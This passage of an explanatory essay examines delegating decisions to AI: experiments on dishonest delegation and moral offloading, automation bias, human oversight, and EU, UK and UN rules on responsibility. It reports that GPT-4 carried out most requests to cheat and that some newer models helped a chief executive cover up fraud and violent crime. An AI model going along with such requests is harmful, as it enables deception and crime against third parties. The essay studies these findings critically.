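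Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because honesty still fell from 95% to 75% with the written rules, which left nothing vague. The researchers hadn't expected this drop. Some people may be less honest simply because they aren't making the report themselves.

The same thing could happen at the relief depot without anyone lying. Few managers would write a rule that the truck must never go to the hamlet, but a manager who raises the weight on fuel costs may get that result without thinking about the hamlet. The experiments didn't test this, but Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction, and their advice would help here too. Before the manager confirms a setting, the planner could show her which settlements would lose deliveries.

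People now give machines many of their instructions in ordinary language, and they asked for less cheating this way than when they used the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask for more from machines than from people. In a second game, participants had to declare their earnings and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%.

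Human agents and GPT-4 differed much more in how often they carried out dishonest requests. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible in the die task, although they could earn a bonus by complying. GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, human agents carried out 26% and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

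A dishonest manager who needs human help therefore has a problem that software may remove. Suppose falsifying the depot's records takes three clerks, each of whom would agree 42% of the time, independently of the others. All three would agree only about 7% of the time. If one program does all three jobs, the manager needs only one agent to comply. (Real clerks also worry about their jobs and copy each other, so 7% is probably too low.)

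An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, attached to each user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. An employer relying on such bans would have to foresee every kind of cheating and write a ban for each.

The models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested newer ones in a scenario where a chief executive tells them to help cover up fraud and violent crime. In ten runs each, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking refused half the time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and GLM 4.7 never did. Obedience to such orders therefore varies between models, and a buyer's choice can matter a great deal. But a model that refuses to hide a killing might still round up the number of deliveries in a report to donors, so an agency would do better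 to test the model it plans to use on the small dishonesties that might tempt its own staff.

### Handing over a choice to feel less responsible

People may also bring in a machine because a decision makes them uncomfortable. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision and have it make the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave significantly less than the others did.

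People with prosocial attitudes, who would normally be expected to give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that the people who chose to involve it were not simply more selfish. People who held ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. The researchers ran another version in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effect of having any machine in between. If the researchers are right, delegation appeals most to people with a conscience, because they have more discomfort to relieve.

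In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a choice closer to the ones a relief agency faces. Participants could direct $5 to a mosquito net for one child or $7 to vitamin A for seven children. They gained nothing either way, and the researchers carried out one in ten of the real choices. Participants could also delegate the decision. In the first experiment, 17% did so when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, which had larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for another participant.

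Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to the AI. This somewhat supports Danaher's hope that machines can relieve people of hard choices. But the participants chose whether to delegate, so some may have delegated because they already felt less responsible.

People also seemed to think better of the AI when they had a use for it. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when a real donation was at stake, and 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical. When participants could delegate only to a person, the stakes made no difference to how they rated AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuade themselves to trust the AI so that they can hand over the decision. The effect is small, but participants had little else on which to base their ratings, because the researchers hadn't told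 them how the AI worked. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would decide better, although the researchers had trained it to imitate participants who made the choice themselves.

Helping to train a machine can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) found that people made more selfish choices when those choices had less influence on the algorithm they were helping to train. This is a concern for designs like the Pittsburgh food charity's, where adding participants makes the system more representative but gives each person less influence.

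*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether people who delegate escape blame, which is different from feeling less responsible. Each of the 149 participants solved visual puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either a person or a program that performed as well as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4, depending on what happened.

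After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers got an average bonus of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the program got €1.30. Delegating to a person made hardly any difference (€0.83 compared with €0.73). The paper describes this as getting rid of guilt, but the researchers measured payments, not how anyone felt. The evidence is also weak, because only this one of their four such comparisons was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). Even if delegation never made any difference, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. Participants also took little advantage of the effect, as 56% delegated to the program and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

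### What small games can show about institutions

Nobody in these experiments could gain much or lose a job. Someone who lied about every die roll could expect to make an extra 25 cents. The results therefore don't show that 85% of hospital managers would cheat if their budgeting software had a dial.

The effect of the interface is more likely to generalise than the percentages, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the interfaces. Köbis and colleagues also cite evidence that people who cheat in die-roll tasks are more likely to dodge fares and mislead customers. They mention ride-sharing software, built to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate in order to create an artificial shortage and raise prices. The people who ran it may never have explicitly asked for that.

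The effect could be weaker or stronger in an institution. Software keeps records, so an auditor can ask a manager why she set the dial where she did, whereas nobody could ask about a private die roll. But one setting can affect thousands of patients she will never meet. She may also gain only indirectly, by meeting a target, which makes it easier to think of the setting as ordinary good management. The games don't show which of these factors matters most, but they give institutions a reason to make managers state the consequences they are choosing.

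### Watching over a machine's decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to overlook what it fails to flag, without checking properly. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research across several professions, links this bias to the fluent, confident way AI systems present their results. People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon an accurate system after seeing it fail once. Detailed explanations don't necessarily help, because a busy doctor may find them tiring to read and fall back on trusting the system.

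Self-interest can make supervision worse. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people did not correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. A depot manager whose bonus depends on fuel savings may be slow to notice that the route-planning software keeps skipping a hamlet.

*Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) studied supervision in moral dilemmas by having 428 people play drone operators in a simulation. In one scenario, toxic gas was spreading from a factory and the drone could deliver gas masks to only one place. An operator might have to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others.

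Each operator worked with an AI and with a human expert, and had 30 seconds for each decision. Whether the expert only gave advice, as it did for some operators, or made a choice that the operator could veto, as it did for others, had no clear effect on how often operators went along with it. They rejected the AI's choice about half the time in the first two decisions. In the last two, they rejected it slightly less often than the human expert's (38% compared with 43% in the final decision). They considered the AI more capable than the human expert but less morally trustworthy.

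These operators did not simply approve whatever the experts advised. But they made only four decisions with each expert, after being told they were ultimately responsible, and a dispatcher with 100 donations to place has less reason to stay alert. By design, the experts also never gave clearly bad advice. This made the comparison between the AI and the human fair, but it means the experiment can't show whether operators would do a supervisor's main job of catching serious mistakes.

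Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded 47 of the last 475 participants because they did not decide in time. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of people's choices, but under a real veto their failure to respond would have let the machine decide.

In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff ran four studies and found no meaningful difference in how persuasive people found moral advice from AI and from humans. Wolff suggests that people readily adopt AI advice to save effort. So a human adviser wouldn't necessarily have made the operators think harder.

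### When a supervisor makes things worse

Ahmed and colleagues say that people and AI complement each other when they achieve together what neither could achieve alone. Whether that happens depends on which decisions the person changes. In the earlier depot example, the software produced 8 bad plans in every 100 and a rested dispatcher produced 5. Suppose the dispatcher now reviews the software's plans. If she corrects half of the bad ones, 4 remain, but if she also replaces 5% of the 92 good plans with bad ones, she adds 4.6. Together they would produce 8.6 bad plans in every 100, more than either would alone.

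If the dispatcher corrected three-quarters of the software's bad plans and spoiled only 2% of its good ones, the two together would produce fewer than 4 bad plans, which is better than either would do alone. To do that, she has to know when her own judgement is better than the software's. Ahmed and colleagues report that people are often poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews research on disaster response and cites 2025 triage experiments by van den Bosch and colleagues. The experiments suggest that people stay more engaged, and that the team complies better with ethical requirements, when software advises or takes over particular tasks than when it performs triage by itself. This is a reason to give people real work to do, but it doesn't show that having someone approve the finished result would have the same benefit.

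Policies that require human oversight often assume that the oversight will work. In a 2022 review of such policies, cited by Longo, Green warns that they may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. A requirement meant to control the software can then protect the people who chose it from blame.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", a term Danaher borrows. The operator protects the organisation and the technology, much as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside.

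At the depot, the nearest person is the dispatcher, and the record shows that she approved the trip that left the clinic without insulin. The record is less likely to include the meeting where someone decided one dispatcher could check every plan.

Experiments on blame don't all point in this direction. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as humans or corporations, except that they blamed an AI less, and thought it had known less, when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people are trying to avoid responsibility gaps. Perhaps people want someone who can properly bear the blame once there is a victim. If so, the operator is in a worse position when there is harm, but the finding doesn't show where the blame goes instead.

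In Tolmeijer and colleagues' simulation, operators held the AI's programmer and seller partly responsible for the harm. On a seven-point scale, they rated the human expert's responsibility at 4.39, the AI's at 2.64, its programmer's at 3.69 and its seller's at 3.81. They rated their own responsibility about the same whether they had worked with the human expert or the AI.

Operators and outsiders may disagree about who is responsible for a mistake. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian in which people held AI more responsible for wrongdoing they had committed themselves than for wrongdoing by others. An operator who sincerely believes that the software made the mistake may therefore face investigators who blame the operator.

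Companies don't always escape blame by pointing to their software. In 2017, Lufthansa attributed a jump in fares to its automated booking system after a rival airline, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, this did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. The laboratory participants who were treated leniently were anonymous and had cost someone else a small bonus, whereas a famous company with angry customers is easier to identify.

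These results are compatible with Elish's idea because delegators and operators are in different positions. The laboratory delegators had handed the task over entirely, as a manager does when she puts the planning software in charge, whereas the dispatcher still has to approve the software's work. A manager who wants to avoid blame can point to the software when people ask about the plan and to the dispatcher when they ask who approved it. Most existing experiments involve one person and one machine, so they provide little evidence about how observers would divide blame between the manager and the dispatcher.

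### Supervising a drone swarm

A person supervising a drone swarm may be able to check very little of what it does. The swarm's many small drones coordinate by following simple local rules, and after an earthquake one operator might supervise dozens of them as they search the rubble. In Longo's view, the operator doesn't need to control each drone. People can keep control over the mission's purpose, where the swarm may go, which risks are acceptable and who should be rescued first, while the drones search and map by themselves.

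Sorting casualties is harder to divide between people and machines. Suppose the software gives each person it finds a category of urgency and a confidence score, and the operator approves the category. An operator who sees only the score can't tell what kind of uncertainty it reflects, such as whether the patient's pulse is weak or the camera had a poor view. Longo cites tests in which a system that estimated heart rates from a drone was wrong by 14.3 beats a minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected how well it worked.

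The software also makes choices before the operator sees anything, such as the order in which casualties appear on her screen, which affects who gets her attention. Suppose the swarm finds 60 people and she has 20 minutes, or 20 seconds for each. The software can't read the heart rates of 20 of them, so it puts them at the end of the list. If she spends 30 seconds on each of the first 40, she never reaches the rest, some of whom may be covered in blood because they are badly hurt. Even if all 40 categories she approves are correct, the people in most danger could still be waiting.

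Some systems estimate the operator's workload from her heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, and adjust how much the swarm does accordingly. This might prevent exhaustion, but she may not know why the software has taken over a task, or be able to object. If the software keeps taking over in difficult moments, it may also cause the moral deskilling that Vallor describes.

Better records would make it easier to judge an operator fairly. Longo recommends recording what the operator could see and what reasons she had at the time, as well as what she approved. Drawing on the philosopher Maureen Sie, Longo also wants reviews to distinguish between operators who were overloaded, those who broke a rule without excuse, and those who reasonably disagreed with the rule. Reviewers can't tell these cases apart from a log that contains only approvals.

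### What a signature is evidence of

A person's signature on a machine's decision is proof only that she had a chance to stop the decision and didn't, but many organisations treat the signature as proof that she and the machine decided together. To count the decision as her judgement too, an organisation needs some reason to think she would have stopped a bad one.

A dispatcher who approves 99% of the software's plans may be working with excellent software or may not be reading them, and her approval record can't show which. The depot could find out by adding 20 flawed plans to the 600 she reviews in a month, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the driver. If she stops 16 of them and rarely rejects a good plan, her review is useful. If she stops only two, the software is making nearly all the decisions alone.

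The manager would then have to find out why. According to work by Sterz and colleagues that Longo cites, an effective supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, adequate information, control over her own conduct and suitable intentions. The dispatcher might lack the power because the truck leaves before she can respond, or the information because her screen doesn't show the clinic's note. Exhaustion could undermine her self-control, and a bonus for fast approvals could give her the wrong intentions. The manager can do something about all of these problems, most of which the dispatcher can do little about.

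If the manager can't fix the problem, she may still be right to use the planner, since it might serve the settlements better than anyone at the depot could. But she should describe it as a system that decides alone and take responsibility for choosing to use it. Keeping the dispatcher's signature on the form would add nothing to the decision and would lead people to blame the dispatcher wrongly.

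## How the law assigns responsibility for automated decisions

An organisation may offer a signature given without thought as proof in court that a person made the decision. To keep responsibility from being lost in this way, lawmakers and judges can require a person to take part in the decision, make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault, put a named company in charge, or impose a duty that nobody can pass on to a contractor.

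### Keeping a person in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right would offer little protection if an organisation could avoid it by having someone sign off on the result.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), faced a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about the underlying data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

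The court held that producing the credit score was itself a decision, because banks relied on it so heavily that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the court had accepted that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked.

As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this depends on how the banks behaved. At a bank whose staff often lent to people with low scores, the same score might only be advice. The court set no percentage, so a bank that follows the score 80% of the time can't be sure how the ruling applies to it. But the test is sensible because it depends on what people do with the software's output rather than on who signed the letter.

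Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody complains, but it has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A public agency will usually need a law that authorises the decision. The CJEU held that this law must include safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to challenge the decision. Decisions that use health data must meet further conditions. Article 22 is therefore weaker than the moral right to a human decision that Susienka defends, because software may often decide first as long as a person will look at the case afterwards.

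People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, the CJEU held that giving someone a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this right. The person must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

These rights protect identifiable people whose data the software processes. The relief depot's planner ranks settlements rather than individuals, so the people in the hamlet probably couldn't use Article 22. The rights also don't help someone whose case an official actually considered, even if the official relied partly on software.

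The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. Its "high-risk" category includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, and software for emergency triage. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even when a person made it.

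The duty of oversight doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives a standards committee time to work out how suppliers can comply.

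Supervisors often defer to software, so much will depend on what "effectively" means. A hospital could give a doctor a training course, an override button and four seconds per patient. That would satisfy a court that asked only whether she had the power to intervene. Courts would do better to ask for evidence that the hospital's overseers catch mistakes, such as the depot could get by planting flawed plans.

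### Making the manufacturer pay without fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain covered by the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

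An injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after its release. So the company that made Matthias's robot dog, which taught itself to gallop and ran into a child, might have to pay even if the company didn't deserve blame.

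The directive also makes it easier to sue over software that outsiders can't inspect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict this defence, but where it applies, the victim bears the loss in the kind of case that worried Matthias.

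The directive is less suited to allocation decisions than to robots that can injure people. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A family that wrongly loses its welfare benefits has lost only money, so it has no claim under the directive. Discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim either.

Even where someone dies, causation can be hard to prove. Suppose a software fault misdirects a donor organ that should have gone to one of four equally ranked patients, chosen by lot, and all four die waiting. Without the fault, one of them would have lived, assuming the transplant worked. But each patient had only a 25% chance of getting the organ, so no family can show that the fault probably caused their relative's death. French courts compensate people for a lost chance, while English courts have generally refused to do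 so for personal injury.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone suing the agency that used the software, rather than the company that made it, therefore depends mostly on national law.

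### Moving responsibility to a named company

When the government authorises a car to drive itself, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how the car drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity" and the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge", and it doesn't make the car a legal person.

| Matter | Who is responsible while the car drives itself |
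|---|---|
| How the car drives, such as its speed or running a red light | The company, which faces regulatory penalties; the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution |
| Insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts | The user-in-charge keeps the driver's usual duties |
| Taking over when the car asks | The user-in-charge, who loses the immunity once the time allowed has run out |
| Compensation for people the car injures | The insurer pays first, under an Act of 2018, and may recover the money from whoever is liable |

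If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. The driver's criminal liability does not move to the company, so the company is not convicted of careless driving. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its managers can commit other offences, notably by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information.

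The car in Porter's example gave Jacinta too little time to take over before it hit a child. The Act requires a car to give its user enough time, and she would have kept her immunity until that time had passed. This rule directly remedies what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. It isn't yet much use to drivers, because the government's 2025 timetable scheduled the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027.

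The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks and have no role in assigning blame or liability. People may speak more freely to inspectors who aren't trying to prosecute them, so the investigations could produce explanations that a trial wouldn't.

Britain can assign responsibility this way for cars because a company seeks permission for a particular model to do a particular job. If a hospital used a general-purpose language model to divide its budget, lawmakers would probably have to name the hospital as the responsible party.

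### A duty that nobody can pass on

The maxim that you can delegate authority but not responsibility has a counterpart in negligence law, the non-delegable duty. Normally, someone who carefully chooses a competent independent contractor isn't liable for the contractor's mistakes. If her duty is non-delegable, she can still hire a contractor but is liable if the contractor does the work carelessly.

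Suppose a hospital admits a man for surgery and hires an outside firm to give the anaesthetic. The firm has an excellent reputation, but its anaesthetist carelessly gives him the wrong dose. The hospital took the man into its care and he had no say in whom it hired, so it can't defend itself by showing that it chose the firm well. The hospital's responsibility here goes beyond vicarious liability for employees.

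The UK Supreme Court set out when non-delegable duties arise in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), after a girl suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors. Roughly, the injured person must be vulnerable or dependent, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant carries out its duty. The defendant must have given a contractor part of that duty to perform, and the contractor must have been negligent in performing it.

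The negligence requirement is hard to apply when the delegate is software, because a program owes nobody a duty of care and so can't be negligent. If the hospital used a dosing program instead of an anaesthetist, the patient would have to identify a person who was careless, such as an engineer at the supplier or a manager who ignored a warning. Judges could extend the rule by asking whether the program's dose would have been negligent if a person had chosen it. Otherwise, a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing its contractors with machines, which is hard to justify to the patient.

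Many allocation decisions are also made before this duty arises. A hospital has taken charge of the patients on its wards, but someone at home on a waiting list may not yet be in anybody's care.

### The Geneva agreement on autonomous weapons

Government experts working under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have drafted a similar principle for war. In their *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, since responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this wording but argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

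That is a good reply. Ruling out the machine doesn't show that any person meets the conditions for blame, so Sparrow couldn't tell from the sentence alone whom to prosecute for bombing soldiers who had surrendered.

The experts adopted a final set of elements by consensus in September 2026. At the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair reported that the elements included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

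On 21 November 2026, the convention's member states agreed in Geneva that the experts should draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

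The instrument's content is also undecided. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a late draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". After Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the prohibitions were removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the agreed wording is as weak as that account suggests. States also haven't settled how much control a person must have. Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

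### One wrong ranking

No country has all of these rules in force, but a single case can show what each technique would achieve. Suppose a public health authority runs a hospital whose software ranks patients for urgent dialysis. One woman has a dangerously high level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Her result is 6 milligrams per decilitre, but the software is set up for micromoles per litre, in which her result would be about 530 and a healthy adult's would be below about 110. It treats the 6 as a healthy result and ranks her last.

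A doctor approves the list of 30 names in two minutes. The last place goes to someone else, and the woman has a cardiac arrest that leaves her with permanent injuries. The supplier's engineers had never tested how the software handles a result in the wrong unit.

If the hospital's doctors nearly always follow the list, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the ranking itself was the decision. The hospital would then need a law that authorised the ranking and included safeguards. The woman could demand to know how her data had produced her rank, and the answer should reveal the mistake, because a reading of 530 would have put her near the top. Her right to have a person review the decision is less useful, since she learned about the ranking only after the cardiac arrest. A duty of effective oversight might have helped her before then if it had forced the hospital to give the doctor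 more than four seconds per patient.

Under the product liability rules, the supplier would have to pay if software that accepts an impossible reading counts as defective. The supplier might reply that the hospital had connected its laboratory wrongly. The woman would still be in a better position than the four transplant families, because without the error she would clearly have had a place.

If lawmakers copied the Automated Vehicles Act, they would name a body to answer to a regulator for the rankings, and the doctor would be immune from penalties for the software's error. She would keep her own duties, so if a nurse had told her the woman was getting worse, she couldn't use the list as an excuse.

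The authority had admitted the woman, so it probably owed her a duty that it couldn't pass on to the supplier, and the engineers' failure to run the test would count as negligence. If they had run every test reasonably expected of them, the claim against the authority would fail, but the claim against the supplier for a defective product might still succeed.

| Technique | What it secures | What it leaves open |
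|---|---|---|
| A person in the decision | Forward-looking responsibility for checking; answerability for how the software used someone's data | Whether the check works; who is to blame if it doesn't |
| Liability without fault | Liability of the manufacturer | Blame; any explanation beyond what the lawsuit needs |
| A named body | Forward-looking responsibility for the system; accountability to a regulator | Blame for individuals inside that body |
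| A non-delegable duty | Liability of the authority for its contractors' carelessness | Harm that nobody caused carelessly; whether the authority's own staff did wrong |

None of these techniques determines who deserves blame. Liability without fault even removes one reason to find out, because the court doesn't have to ask why nobody ran the test. That is a real drawback, but probably an acceptable one, because if the woman had to prove that a particular engineer was to blame, she might wait years and get nothing.

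The law does more to secure explanations, but mostly of how the machine worked. The hospital would have to tell the patient how a creatinine reading of 6 put her last. It might never have to tell her why the authority bought software that nobody had tested with its own laboratory, or who decided that one doctor could check 30 patients in two minutes. An inspector like those in the Automated Vehicles Act could ask both questions. Without one, she would have to rely on a public inquiry or on the director agreeing to meet her and answer.
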